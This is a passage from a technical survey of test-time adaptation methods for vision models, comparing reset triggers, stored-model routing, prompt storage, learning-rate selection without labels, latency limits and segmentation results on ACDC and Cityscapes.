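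Over nine streams of hard CCC, ROID's accuracy was 22.2% with ASR and 15.4% with RDumb's timer. ASR also increased the time per batch from 0.125 to 0.200 seconds. Lim and colleagues chose ASR's settings on a small held-out part of hard CCC, the level where ASR gained most, and used them everywhere.

All these tests involve classifying whole images. When a car joins an empty motorway, its camera would suddenly show mostly road and sky, which could trigger a reset although nothing is wrong. If frames arrive one at a time, C would also describe only a single scene, so a developer would have to collect scores over many frames.

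*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) tests a simpler trigger that resets the model when the entropy of its predictions is unusually far from its recent average. On medium CCC, accuracy averaged 44.2%, compared with 41.6% for RDumb. Most of the gain came from the fastest-changing streams (37.4% to 43.1%), with little on the slowest (44.7% to 45.2%). Moving all weights only part of the way back gave 41.7%, so a partial reset isn't always better than a full one. The evidence is limited to one benchmark, and the paper gives its gain as 2–3 points in one place and 3–5 in another. The trigger also reacts to any sudden change in entropy, so new weather can cause a reset even if the model is adapting well.

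### Routing images to stored models

Even a well-timed reset makes the model learn each night from the beginning. *Test-time Adaptation in the Dynamic World with Compound Domain Knowledge Management* (2022) proposed keeping a separate trainable module for each condition and choosing among them by image style. Vray, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *ReservoirTTA*, developed this idea into an add-on for existing adaptation methods. It processes each batch in five steps:

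1. The early layers of a separate, frozen network, VGG-19, extract features from the images. The logarithm of each channel's variance becomes one entry in a style vector.
2. ReservoirTTA compares this vector with the centre of each known style cluster. If even the nearest centre is farther away than a threshold, it creates a new cluster. The threshold comes from distances between source images, so setting it requires source data.
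3. For a new cluster, it copies the stored model whose predictions on the batch are the most confident and varied.
4. It averages the weights of all stored models, giving more weight to those with closer clusters, and uses the result to label the batch.
5. It then trains only the model with the nearest cluster.

If the system routes inputs to the correct stored adaptation, an hour of night driving leaves the daytime weights unchanged. A single model cannot stay close to the best weights for both day and night if those weights are far apart.

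The theory in *ReservoirTTA* also explains why separate models still need protection. Random differences between gradients make the variance of the weights grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the method mixes 99% of the updated weights with 1% of the source weights after each step, the variance levels off at about the amount that 49 steps would add without mixing. But the bound on collapse assumes that the weights move towards the right values on average. Consistently wrong pseudo-labels break that assumption, and they can do so in a stored night model as easily as in a single model used for all conditions.

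Lim and colleagues' results illustrate this weakness. On hard CCC, ETA with ReservoirTTA scored 1.2%, slightly below the source model, while ETA with RDumb's timer scored 9.8%. On medium CCC, ReservoirTTA scored higher, with 42.0% compared with 39.4% for RDumb.

Another test repeated four difficult ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times, which should favour a method that stores adaptations. The table gives ROID's percentage accuracy with each add-on.

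| Add-on to ROID | First visit | Twentieth visit | Mean of all visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.3 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| RDumb | 35.6 | 35.8 | 37.2 |
| ReservoirTTA | 31.5 | 37.1 | 36.8 |
| ASR | 35.7 | 43.0 | 41.6 |

In tests by Lim and colleagues, ReservoirTTA improved with repetition but never made up for its weak start, and its mean was below that of ROID alone. Vray and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed RDumb, CoTTA and PeTTA in their own tests. Lim and colleagues' results come from a competing team's implementation, but they show that stored models don't guarantee an advantage even when conditions recur. ROID alone may do well because the same weights can suit several corruptions.

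### Storing prompts instead of models

*DPCore* (Zhang, Mehra and colleagues, 2024) leaves a vision transformer's weights unchanged and trains a prompt, a few extra vectors that the network processes alongside the image patches. Each vector has 768 numbers in the version the paper uses. Training moves the mean and standard deviation of the batch's features closer to the source-domain values, which DPCore estimates in advance from 300 unlabelled source images.

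DPCore stores each prompt with the feature statistics of the images it was trained on, measured without a prompt. For a new batch, it mixes the stored prompts, giving more weight to those with similar statistics, and checks whether the mixture helps:

ratio = distance to source features with the mixed prompt / distance without it

Suppose the distance is 10 without a prompt and 4 with the mixture, and the threshold is 0.8 (invented figures). The ratio is 0.4, so DPCore reuses the mixture, refines it with one training step and updates the stored prompts in proportion to their weights. If the distance fell only to 9, the ratio would be 0.9, and DPCore would train and store a new prompt. ReservoirTTA routes by similarity alone, whereas DPCore's check also measures how a stored adaptation affects the features. But features can move closer to the source average without the model predicting the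 right class.

The check matters because a prompt trained on the wrong condition can increase error. A prompt trained on Gaussian noise gave 40.4% error on shot noise, almost as good as the 39.9% from a prompt trained on shot noise itself. But on reduced contrast, the same prompt raised the error from 91.4% to 95.7%.

Storing adaptations helped most on irregular streams. When Zhang and colleagues replaced ImageNet-C's regular sequence with a Continual Dynamic Change stream, DPCore's error rose from 39.9% to 42.1%, while the error of ViDA, which trains the same adapters throughout, rose from 43.4% to 52.1%. When a domain appears briefly, there may not be enough images to train a new adaptation, but a stored prompt can continue from the domain's previous appearance.

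### Weighting adaptation by the probability of a new domain

DOSE, which Li Combeau and colleagues proposed as a remedy for overwritten statistics, estimates how likely each image is to come from the newest domain. For every domain, it records the mean and log-variance of each colour channel and of features from the first block of a frozen copy of the initial network. Freezing the copy keeps old records comparable with new images after the main network has changed.

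These numbers form a vector s(x) for each image. DOSE describes each domain by the mean and variance of its vectors, which take up a few kilobytes. It then calculates how well a new image fits every domain d:

P(d | x) = exp(ℓ_d(x)) / Σ exp(ℓ_d′(x)), summed over all recorded domains d′

Here ℓ_d(x) is the log probability density of s(x) under domain d. Suppose fog is the new domain, and an image has log densities of −10 for fog, −12 for clear weather and −15 for night. The probability of fog is 1/(1 + e⁻² + e⁻⁵), or 88%. DOSE applies the fog adaptation in proportion to this probability, so an image that almost certainly shows clear weather gets almost none of it.

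The next table gives accuracy in percent for ResNets, averaged over six benchmarks. The buffer holds 200 images from earlier domains.

| Method | Trained domains, no buffer | New domain, no buffer | Trained domains, with buffer | New domain, with buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.6 | 30.4 | 65.9 | 43.2 |
| Same adaptation for every image | 39.3 | 56.4 | 42.3 | 55.7 |
| DOSE | 58.6 | 55.1 | 65.7 | 55.1 |

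Without a buffer, DOSE keeps nearly all the gain on the new domain and is more accurate on the trained domains than the model with no adaptation. With a buffer, it no longer improves accuracy on the trained domains, but it still avoids the loss of more than 23 points that uniform adaptation causes.

DOSE must be told when each training phase and each preview of a new domain starts and ends, and each preview must contain a single domain. A developer can meet these conditions by collecting a batch of fog footage, but they don't hold when a car drives into fog. The probabilities also cover only recorded domains and always add up to 1, so DOSE will still match an image from the first snowfall to one of those domains.

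### From day to night and back

An invented example shows the tradeoffs in a drive with 30 minutes of daylight, 30 of night and 30 more of daylight. The source model scores 75 mIoU by day and 40 at night. Adaptation raises the night score steadily to 50 over five minutes, where it stays. The night-adapted weights score 65 by day and don't recover unless the system resets or switches. The timer resets the model every 25 minutes. The last two systems recognise a change of conditions after one minute and make no updates during that minute.

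| System | First day | Night | Second day | Whole drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reset | 75 | 49.2 | 65 | 63.1 |
| Reset every 25 minutes | 75 | 48.3 | 70 | 64.4 |
| Reset after each detected change | 75 | 48.8 | 74.7 | 66.2 |
| Switching between stored models | 75 | 48.8 | 74.7 | 66.2 |

The timer resets the model 20 minutes into the night, which forces it to adapt again, and doesn't remove the night weights until halfway through the second day. Switching does no better than resetting after each change, because the source model is already the right one for daylight. Switching helps only if a second night follows. The stored night model then averages 49.7, compared with 48.8 for a model that has to adapt from the beginning.

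That advantage is less than a point because adaptation takes only five minutes. If a change in conditions lasts only two minutes, as in a tunnel or a rain shower, a model that starts from the source each time would never reach 50, so storage could matter more. The example also assumes that the night model never deteriorates. If errors had reduced its score to 30, switching back to it the next night would restore the damaged weights. A safer system would monitor and reset each stored model separately.

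### Wrong matches and growing storage

When a system routes a frame to the wrong stored model, that model labels the frame and may then train on it. If a system sends 5% of the frames from a 30-minute daytime drive at 30 frames per second to the night model and updates on every frame, the night model receives 2,700 daytime updates with no night frames between them. A developer can reduce this risk by labelling ambiguous frames without training on them.

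Appearance is an imperfect guide to which weights will work. According to Vray and colleagues, zoom blur and defocus blur have nearly identical style statistics, so ReservoirTTA may put both in one cluster. Sharing weights is harmful only if the two need different adaptations. If the threshold for creating a cluster is too low, light rain and heavy rain get separate models with too little data each. If it is too high, night and fog may share one model and overwrite each other's adaptation.

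Storage depends mainly on how many weights the method trains. Lim and colleagues count 53,100 trainable scales and shifts in a ResNet-50, out of 25.5 million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, one stored copy of these takes up about 0.2 MB, and twenty take up about 4 MB. A method like CoTTA would need twenty copies of the full network, or about 2 GB.

ReservoirTTA stores only the trainable weights and limits the number of models. Once it reaches the limit, images from a new condition have to share an existing model. DPCore sets no strict limit, so it could keep adding prompts during a long and varied drive. *One Pool Is Not Enough* (2026) merges neighbouring clusters when its memory is full, but those clusters contain images, which can be grouped together without changing each other. Merging two adapted models would combine their weights, and the result may suit neither condition.

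## Choosing the learning rate and meeting the time limit without labels

Every method that updates a model's weights during deployment needs a learning rate, and most also need several thresholds. In ordinary training, a developer tries a range of values and keeps the one that scores best on labelled validation images. A car entering fog has no labels for the images it captures, and its model must also finish each update before too many new frames arrive.

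### Where published settings come from

Developers can use the default settings published in a method's paper, or settings that scored well on a different, labelled benchmark. Researchers can also run every candidate on the test stream and keep the one that scores best against the test labels, which a deployed system doesn't have. Scores obtained this way are an upper limit on what the method could achieve.

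*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) reports that most papers don't explain how they chose their settings. One exception is *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025), which tried four learning rates for each method, from 0.001 down to 0.000001, and kept the one with the lowest mean error. On ImageNet-C, the best rate for Tent was 0.001 with one source model and 0.000001 with another, so a rate copied from a paper that used a different source model could be a thousand times too high.

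Li Combeau and colleagues were stricter in the labelled training phases of their experiments. They chose the learning rate for each benchmark from validation scores on other benchmarks, without using any test images. This gave one rate for all the ResNets and another for all the ViTs. That consistency is encouraging, but these phases trained on correct labels, and a poor rate does less damage when the labels are correct.

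### A learning-rate sweep on a day-to-night drive

Sójka and colleagues varied CoTTA's learning rate on CarlaTTA's simulated day-to-night drive, repeated for 20 rounds. The source model's mIoU was 58.4. The table gives the average mIoU over the whole stream for the usual moving teacher and for a teacher frozen at the source weights.

| Learning rate | CoTTA, moving teacher | CoTTA, frozen teacher |
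|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 4.9 | 21.6 |
| 0.0025 | 33.9 | 54.3 |
| 0.00025 (default) | 50.9 | 60.8 |
| 0.000025 | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| 0.0000025 | 61.5 | 61.7 |

At its default learning rate, CoTTA scored 7.5 points lower than the unchanged model, but at one hundredth of that rate it scored 3.1 points higher, and the choice of teacher hardly mattered. With the moving teacher, the score fell from round to round at every rate except the lowest.

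Slow adaptation therefore protected the model about as well as freezing the teacher did, at least for 20 rounds. It may only have delayed some of the damage, because if updates push the weights in a constant direction, 20 rounds at the lowest rate move them about as far as a fifth of one round at the default rate. But smaller steps also lower the limit that CoTTA's random restoration puts on average drift, so the benefit may last beyond 20 rounds.

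The lowest learning rate in the sweep gave the best score, and an even lower one might have done better. The training may have contributed nothing, because this version of CoTTA also recomputes the normalisation statistics on every frame, which can raise the score without changing any trained weight. The sweep compares CoTTA only with the source model, so it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of recomputing the statistics. Repeating the sweep with a learning rate of zero included would help separate them.

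A low rate also does nothing to prevent the loss from overwritten normalisation statistics.

### Transferring settings between benchmarks

Sójka and colleagues also compared the three ways of choosing a learning rate on long classification streams. For the transferred setting, they picked the rate that scored best on 20 rounds of ImageNet-C and used it for all the streams. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the long versions of CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and DomainNet-126.

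| Method | Teacher | Default | Transferred | Chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | moving | 47.2 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| | frozen | 57.1 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| CoTTA | moving | 51.2 | 40.0 | 59.5 |
| | frozen | 50.1 | 46.0 | 53.1 |
| RoTTA | moving | 47.3 | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| | frozen | 52.3 | 52.4 | 52.5 |

CoTTA with a moving teacher is the best method in the table when its learning rate is chosen using the test labels, and the worst when the rate is transferred from ImageNet-C. With the ImageNet-C rate, it averages 40.0% accuracy, below the source model's 41.4%. The entire drop from the default rate comes from CIFAR-10-C, where accuracy fell from 56.0% to 11.2%, because the transferred rate was the same as the default on the other three streams.

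The averages make the transfer look slightly better than it is, because one of the four streams is ImageNet-C, whose labels were used to choose the rate. AdaContrast and RoTTA still gained from the transfer. A labelled benchmark can therefore be useful for choosing the rate, but the loss from one bad match can exceed the combined gains from the good ones.

Accuracy is also sensitive to settings other than the learning rate. CoTTA's probability of restoring a weight worked best at 0.1 on CIFAR-10-C, with 73.1% accuracy. On DomainNet-126, the same probability gave 26.9% accuracy, compared with 55.0% at 0.00001.

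### Criteria that need no test labels

Cygert and colleagues tested whether a measurable signal could replace the labels. They ran seven adaptation methods, most of them with 8 or 16 combinations of settings, and let each criterion pick one. Three criteria use only the unlabelled stream:

- Entropy favours the settings that give the most confident predictions.
- Consistency favours settings under which predictions stay the same when the image is altered.
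- Neighbourhood density favours settings that place images with similar predictions close together in feature space.

Two other criteria use labels, one from source images and the other from a different benchmark. The researchers also tried labelling 100 random test images. The next table gives the resulting accuracy in percent on one round of ImageNet-C, with batches of 10. The source model scored 18.0%.

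| Criterion | Tent | EATA | AdaContrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test labels | 31.4 | 36.0 | 33.3 |
| 100 test labels | 30.3 | 32.3 | 31.8 |
| Accuracy on source images | 28.0 | 28.9 | 33.3 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-100-C | 31.1 | 14.6 | 31.8 |
| Consistency | 29.8 | 23.4 | 3.9 |
| Neighbourhood density | 28.0 | 19.3 | 31.8 |
| Entropy | 1.5 | 2.0 | 33.3 |

Entropy fails badly as a criterion for choosing settings for Tent and EATA because both methods already minimise it. The settings with the lowest entropy are those that made the model collapse most completely. Consistency fails in the same way for AdaContrast, which trains the model to give consistent predictions. Cygert and colleagues therefore suggest using a criterion that the method doesn't optimise. On standard streams, the settings chosen this way usually came within a few points of the best.

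Neighbourhood density stopped working on longer streams. When ImageNet-R was repeated ten times, it picked settings that left AdaContrast with 7.4% accuracy. Settings from another benchmark also failed. On ten rounds of CIFAR-100-C, they gave Tent 28.7% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for the best settings. Any tuning stream therefore needs to be about as long as the car will drive between resets.

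Of the criteria that need no test labels, only accuracy on source images clearly separated working settings from collapsed ones, though it seldom found the best setting. A forgetting test also measures accuracy on clear source images, so a developer can use one set of images for both. The check is biased, since a model that never changes will pass it, so it is better suited to ruling out dangerous learning rates than to choosing among the safe ones.

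The choice of criterion also changes how the methods rank. When settings were chosen using all the test labels, EATA ranked second of the seven methods and Tent sixth, but Tent beat EATA under four of the five criteria that use no test labels. In medical segmentation, *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) likewise reports that entropy and consistency fluctuate under domain shift and give unstable results across hospitals.

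### When the evidence cannot settle the choice

A better criterion may not exist for some decisions. Jhawar and Wang (2026) prove in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* that if two equally likely situations produce the same evidence but need different methods, any rule based on that evidence will be wrong at least half the time.

Their simplest example has two classes of numbers, centred on −2 and +2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a boundary at 0. If a change of conditions adds 1 to every number, the mean rises from 0 to 1, and moving the boundary to 1 restores the original accuracy. If the classes stay where they are but three quarters of the numbers belong to the upper class, the mean is also 1, but moving the boundary up to 1 increases the error because the best boundary is now slightly below 0. The mean alone is not enough to tell which change has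 happened. The same ambiguity arises when a channel's mean changes in a street-scene model, since either fog or a passing lorry could be the cause.

Correcting even a real shift helps only if the shift is larger than the noise in its estimate. Jhawar and Wang show that the unchanged model does better when the shift is below about √(μ² + σ²)/√n, where n is the number of values in the batch, ±μ are the class centres and σ is the standard deviation. In this example, the break-even shift is 0.45 for a batch of 25 and 0.22 for a batch of 100.

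The experiments used five options: the source model, recomputed statistics, Tent, ROID and DeYO, another entropy-based method. Each test compared two streams of the same images, one shuffled and one with similar classes grouped together. The best option differed between the two streams in 157 of 270 pairs from CIFAR-100-C and 33 of 36 from DomainNet-126. Summaries that ignore the order of the images are essentially the same for both streams, so they can't predict this difference.

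Jhawar and Wang then trained selectors on labelled results from some kinds of shift and tested them on others. On DomainNet-126, a selector given 11 numbers describing how the source model's predictions change over time picked the best option in 93.3% of cases. A selector given a richer summary that ignores order did so in 45.6%, the same as always keeping the source model. The advantage disappeared on CIFAR-100-C streams with randomly varied structure. A developer should therefore train such a selector on recorded drives with frames in their original order.

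### Accuracy under a time limit

Most benchmarks pause the stream until the model has finished adapting. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, remove that pause and score a method in three ways:

- With a hard deadline, new images arrive at a fixed rate, and any that the model has no time for count as failures.
- With a delay penalty, the model processes every image, but a correct prediction is worth less the later it arrives.
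- With a fixed budget, the model adapts until it has used up its allowance of extra computing time, then continues without updates.

In the main experiment, nine methods adapted a ResNet-50 to each of the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C under 16 time limits, for a total of 240 comparisons. CMF, the method that won most often without a limit, lost 211 of them. No other method won consistently, and the best choice depended on both the corruption and the limit. The rankings remained unstable in more than 750 tests that included other networks, datasets and hardware. These tests adapt to one corruption at a time, so they measure how much delay hurts performance but not how it affects forgetting.

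For the hard deadline, Sreeram and colleagues define

utility = α × accuracy on the processed images

where α is the share of images that the model processes. To beat a source model that keeps up with the stream and has accuracy a₀, an adapted model must score more than a₀/α on the images it does process.

Suppose a car's camera records 10 frames per second, and the model needs 250 milliseconds to label a frame and update its weights. A buffer holds only the latest frame.

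1. Frame 1 arrives at 0 ms and occupies the model until 250 ms. Frame 2 arrives at 100 ms, and frame 3 replaces it in the buffer at 200 ms.
2. The model processes frame 3 from 250 to 500 ms and misses frames 4 and 5.
3. Frame 6 arrives at 500 ms, and the pattern repeats.

The model processes two frames in every five, so α is 0.4. To match the source model overall, its accuracy on those frames must be 2.5 times the source model's. If the source model is right more than 40% of the time, no adaptation method can beat it. Counting a missed frame as a complete failure is harsh, because the car could reuse the previous labels. But at 50 km/h the car travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, far enough for the person at the kerb to appear in a different part of the image.

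Updating less often helps far more than a small gain in speed. Suppose labelling takes 40 of the 250 milliseconds, and the model updates only once per second, so it misses one frame in ten. To match a source model with 60% accuracy, it now needs 66.7% accuracy on the frames it labels, instead of an impossible 150%. However, it makes one update per second instead of four, so adapting to fog takes about four times as long. Any learning rate or reset interval tuned at one update per frame also needs checking again.

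A second copy of the network could train in the background while the first labels every frame. This avoids missed frames but needs enough computing power for both copies, which Sreeram and colleagues think is often too much for small devices.

### Time and memory of different methods

Sójka and colleagues timed several methods on 10,000 small CIFAR images with one graphics card. The source model took 3.4 seconds, AdaContrast 25.3, RoTTA 27.7 and CoTTA 40.7. Freezing the teacher changed these times by half a second at most. MEMO took 508.4 seconds, about 150 times as long as the source model. However, it was the method least sensitive to its settings in tests by Cygert and colleagues, because it adapts to several altered versions of each image and then returns to the source weights.

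Memory use depends on how many weights a method trains and how many copies of the model it keeps. A ResNet-50 takes about 102 MB at four bytes per weight, so CoTTA's student, teacher and source copies need about 306 MB. Training every weight with Adam, a common optimiser, adds a gradient and two running averages per weight, for another 306 MB. Tent trains so few weights that it avoids nearly all of the memory Adam adds, but it still has to store the much larger layer inputs for the backward pass.

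### Using a few labels

If people can label some of the incoming images, the model can train on correct answers. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) requests at most one label per batch of 64 images. It uses its labels on batches with many confident predictions, where a correction should be most reliable. Within such a batch, it selects the image whose prediction differs most from that of a moving-average copy of the model. The model then trains on this label and on the entropy of the other predictions.

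On one continuous round of ImageNet-C, the error was 53.3% with one label per batch, compared with 56.9% for ETA, the best method without labels. Tent's error was 70.9% and CoTTA's was 69.8%, but their settings may have been unfavourable, since Sójka and colleagues measured about 63% for both with the same type of network and batch size. The first few labels help most. On ImageNet-R, one label for every five batches reduced a ResNet-50's error from 58.0% to 53.9%.

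In a car, the labels would come too late, because nobody can label a street scene within seconds. Huzaifa and colleagues found that methods of this kind get much worse when labels are delayed. A more practical option is for the developer to label some foggy and night-time frames before release and use them to choose the settings. In tests by Cygert and colleagues, 100 labelled images usually led to settings within one point of the best.

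Labelling only the condition in an image, such as "snow", takes less work than labelling the objects. For driving footage, one word could cover a whole recording, whereas segmentation labels have to cover every pixel. *DOME* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses condition labels before deployment to train a network that describes an image's conditions as a set of means and standard deviations. After deployment, a small adapter converts this description into scales and shifts for a vision transformer. Entropy minimisation trains the adapter along with the transformer's own scales and shifts, so the stream needs no labels.

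Xu and colleagues report state-of-the-art image classification results for DOME, including on ImageNet-C, but its training conditions included corruptions of the same types and severity as that benchmark, applied to different photographs. The 16 conditions held out from training, such as graffiti and spatter, are the fairer test. DOME still trains weights by minimising entropy, so a developer has to choose a learning rate for it too.

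## What the results on segmentation and other dense tasks show

Most of the experiments described so far test models that classify whole images. Segmentation models use much the same update rules, but a method that improves classification can make segmentation of street scenes worse.

### How segmentation differs from classification

Large classes such as road and sky dominate a loss averaged over pixels, but mIoU weights every class equally, so an update can lower both the loss and mIoU.

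The model also tends to mislabel neighbouring pixels together. Suppose a coat covers 2,000 pixels and the model mislabels 600 of them. If the errors were scattered, each mislabelled pixel would have correctly labelled neighbours, and averaging the predictions for several resized copies of the frame would remove many of the errors. In fog, the 600 pixels are more likely to form one patch where the coat blends into the wall. Every pixel in the patch supports the same wrong label, so the 600 predictions provide little more evidence than one.

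In classification tests, models often adapt to 50 or more images at once, but a model in a car usually gets one frame at a time, so each update reflects a single street.

High resolution makes every step expensive. For their ACDC test, Wang, Fink and colleagues shrank the frames from 1920 × 1080 pixels to 960 × 540 and scored the predictions at the original size. This leaves a quarter of the pixels, but a distant person is only half as wide. CoTTA is slow even at the lower resolution, because its teacher processes uncertain frames at seven sizes, each with a mirrored copy. The areas of these copies add up to

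2 × (0.5² + 0.75² + 1² + 1.25² + 1.5² + 1.75² + 2²) ≈ 25.4

times the area of the original frame. Measured run times fit this estimate. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *From Question to Exploration*, report that the source model took 1.7 minutes on ACDC, Tent 2.0 minutes and CoTTA 68.2 minutes, about 40 times as long as the source model. If the source model only just keeps up with the camera, CoTTA can process about one frame in forty.

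### Normalisation methods on street scenes

Yi and colleagues were among the first to test systematically whether the classic adaptation methods also work for segmentation. They used Segformer-B5, the largest version of the segmentation transformer, and normally adapted it to one frame at a time. They tested on the four ACDC conditions and two versions of Cityscapes with added fog or rain. The table gives mIoU.

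| Version | ACDC fog | ACDC night | ACDC rain | ACDC snow | Cityscapes fog | Cityscapes rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 68.2 | 39.5 | 59.7 | 57.6 | 74.2 | 66.6 |
| Recomputed statistics, no training | 62.0 | 37.3 | 55.1 | 52.7 | 73.3 | 65.9 |
| Tent, four frames per batch | 64.4 | 39.8 | 57.3 | 54.0 | 71.6 | 66.7 |
| Tent with the stored statistics | 68.1 | 39.4 | 60.1 | 57.1 | 74.1 | 66.5 |

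Recomputing the statistics lowered the score on every test set. When Tent kept the stored statistics and trained only the scales and shifts, its average was 60.9, almost the same as the source model's 61.0. (The paper gives 59.9, which doesn't match its six scores.) Most of the harm therefore came from recomputing the statistics.

Yi and colleagues tried to estimate the statistics better by using batches of up to ten frames, and by correcting the frame's statistics with source statistics or a running average. Better estimates reduced the drop in performance, but none improved on the source model, and the corrected versions only matched it.

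Yi and colleagues blame inaccurate estimates of the new domain's statistics. As evidence, they report that the statistics Tent used never match those of a model trained on the foggy images. This is hard to interpret, because networks with different weights need different statistics, even for the same foggy images.

### Why new statistics hurt Segformer

Maharana and colleagues offer a simpler explanation in their 2026 survey, but it conflicts with the measured scores. They attribute the failure of Tent and recomputed statistics to Segformer's use of layer normalisation, and describe batch normalisation as absent from transformers. If Segformer had no batch normalisation, recomputing its statistics would leave the score at 56.7. Wang, Fink and colleagues instead measured a drop to 52.0 on ACDC, and the four ACDC scores from Yi and colleagues also average about 52.

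Recomputing the batch normalisation statistics harms Segformer, possibly because its only batch normalisation layer is in the output head. Channels this close to the output tend to respond to what is in the scene as well as how the scene looks, so their averages depend on the mix of classes in the frame.

Suppose one channel indicates "road" and has a stored mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. In a frame that is 80% road, the channel's value is 4 on road pixels and −1 elsewhere, which gives a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. Normalizing a road pixel with the stored statistics gives (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, while using the frame's own statistics gives (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5. The evidence for "road" shrinks by two thirds because the frame contains a lot of road, even though the weather hasn't changed.

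The Segformer result of Li Combeau and colleagues also fits this explanation. They estimated the statistics over a whole preview of the new domain, and their score fell by only 0.1 points, probably because averaging over many frames evens out the mix of classes.

The scarcity of batch normalisation helps explain why Tent can't gain much. Yi and colleagues replaced a growing share of Tent's own predictions with correct labels. The score hardly moved when Tent trained only the batch normalisation parameters, but it rose strongly when Tent trained the other weights. Adjusting one layer near the output apparently isn't enough, however good the labels are.

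Unlike Segformer, convolutional networks have batch normalisation throughout, including in early layers that respond to contrast and texture. When Song and colleagues recomputed these layers' statistics on Cityscapes-C, mIoU rose considerably. The failures Yi and colleagues reported therefore apply to Segformer with very small batches, and don't rule out the same methods for other segmentation networks.

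Implementation details can affect results as much as the network does. In the ACDC test by Wang, Fink and colleagues, Tent scored 69.0 in the first round of fog, while only recomputing the normalization statistics for each frame scored 62.3. Tent is unlikely to have scored this high if it had also used each frame's statistics, so this version probably kept the stored ones. If so, its later decline in fog came from changes to the trained weights. Comparing Tent scores from different papers therefore requires knowing which statistics each version used.

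### What the teacher adds

Yi and colleagues also tested two parts of CoTTA separately, the moving-average teacher and the altered copies of each frame. The table gives the average mIoU over ACDC's four conditions. The source model scored 56.3.

| What trains | Pseudo-labels from the original frame | Pseudo-labels from altered copies |
|---|---|---|
| One network on its own predictions | 42.7 | 24.4 |
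| A student with a moving teacher | 55.9 | 58.4 |

Training on pseudo-labels without a teacher severely lowered the score, and the altered copies lowered it further. Adding the teacher prevented nearly all of this loss, but the system outscored the source model only when it used both the teacher and the altered copies.

That gain may have little to do with training. Yi and colleagues gave the unchanged source model the same altered copies and averaged its predictions, and it did better than the student and teacher with both parts. A fair baseline for CoTTA is therefore the source model with averaged predictions. The ACDC comparisons by Wang, Fink and colleagues, Ni and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues all use the plain source model, so some of their gains may be possible without adaptation.

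A moving teacher can also limit the gain from good labels. In another experiment, without altered copies, Yi and colleagues replaced more and more of the pseudo-labels with correct ones. The single network improved from 59 to 74 mIoU, while the student-teacher version stayed at 69. The two were about level when 1% of the labels were correct, or about 20,700 pixels in a full-size ACDC frame. The teacher's slow averaging may be one cause. With the usual factor of 0.999, a teacher has absorbed only a third of the student's earliest changes after 400 frames.

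The claim that a teacher makes results independent of frame order has weaker support. Across five random orders, the student-teacher scores ranged from 76.7 to 82.1 on foggy Cityscapes and from 79.3 to 83.9 on rainy Cityscapes. These ranges of about five points are larger than most gains in this field, though Yi and colleagues call the results similar.

In their continual test, which repeated ACDC's four conditions four times, the student-teacher version gradually got worse and finished below Tent. Wang, Fink and colleagues found no such decline in the full CoTTA method over ten rounds. CoTTA's random restoration of weights may explain the difference, but neither test isolates that step.

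### Rare classes and confidence

Correct labels don't solve every problem with rare classes. Yi and colleagues trained the source model on ACDC's foggy images with all the true labels. Recall, the share of a class's pixels that the model finds, rose for most classes. Precision, the share of its predictions for a class that are right, fell for some of the rare ones. If this happened with riders, a car's model would miss fewer of them but make more false detections.

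Yi and colleagues report that giving rare classes more weight pixel by pixel didn't help and could lower the score. Resampling whole regions worked better and reduced the differences between classes, which makes sense if the pixels within a region share the same errors.

Altered copies helped the rare classes most. In ACDC fog they raised the IoU of common classes by 0.1 points, of medium ones by 2.4 and of rare ones by 4.4. The same experiment reports that the F1 score of the rare classes fell by 1.1 points, and Yi and colleagues conclude that the copies reduce precision. However, F1 is the same measure as the Dice score, and for a single class

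F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

so the two always rise and fall together. They can move in opposite directions only after averaging over classes or images. The lower F1 average doesn't show that the model became less precise on any particular rare class.

Adaptation also made the confidence scores less reliable. In ACDC fog, the source model had a calibration error of 9.8%, and Tent, the student-teacher version and the source model with averaged predictions all had larger errors. This matters for methods that use confidence to decide which pixels to train on or when to use altered copies of an image.

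Yi and colleagues suggest training the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image. Tent applied to these layers averaged 61.5 over the six test sets, a small gain over the source model's 61.0, but its night score was slightly lower than the source model's.

TTAP trains attention layers and a prompt built from each frame's frequency patterns. In the paper that introduced it, TTAP scored 57.2 on ACDC, just below CoTTA's 57.6, but took 6.0 minutes compared with CoTTA's 68.2. CoTTA's benefit varied by test in the same comparison. It gained 1.0 point on foggy Cityscapes and 2.1 on rainy Cityscapes, but lost 3.1 and 0.7 on two other Cityscapes tests marked "GTA" and "Syn". Over all five sets, it was practically level with the source model.

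### Ten rounds and three rounds on ACDC

Cityscapes-to-ACDC, which repeats 400 images each of fog, night, rain and snow, has become the usual test for continual adaptation in segmentation. All the results in the next table use Segformer-B5, frames of 960 × 540 pixels and one frame per batch where the papers state it, but they differ in the number of rounds.

The first four rows come from Wang, Fink and colleagues. Ni and colleagues provide the scores for DAT, which trains a small selection of weights, and for DePT and VDP, which train prompts. Zhu and colleagues provide the remaining scores, including those for SVDP, which uses sparse prompts, and OBAO, which stores confidently labelled test images. Each round's score is the average mIoU over the four conditions.

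| Method | Rounds | First round | Last round | Night, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 10 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 40.3 |
| Recomputed statistics | 10 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 38.0 |
| Tent | 10 | 56.7 | 47.8 | 29.8 |
| CoTTA | 10 | 58.6 | 58.6 | 41.0 |
| DePT | 3 | 56.5 | 49.7 | 38.0 |
| VDP | 3 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 41.0 |
| DAT | 3 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 44.2 |
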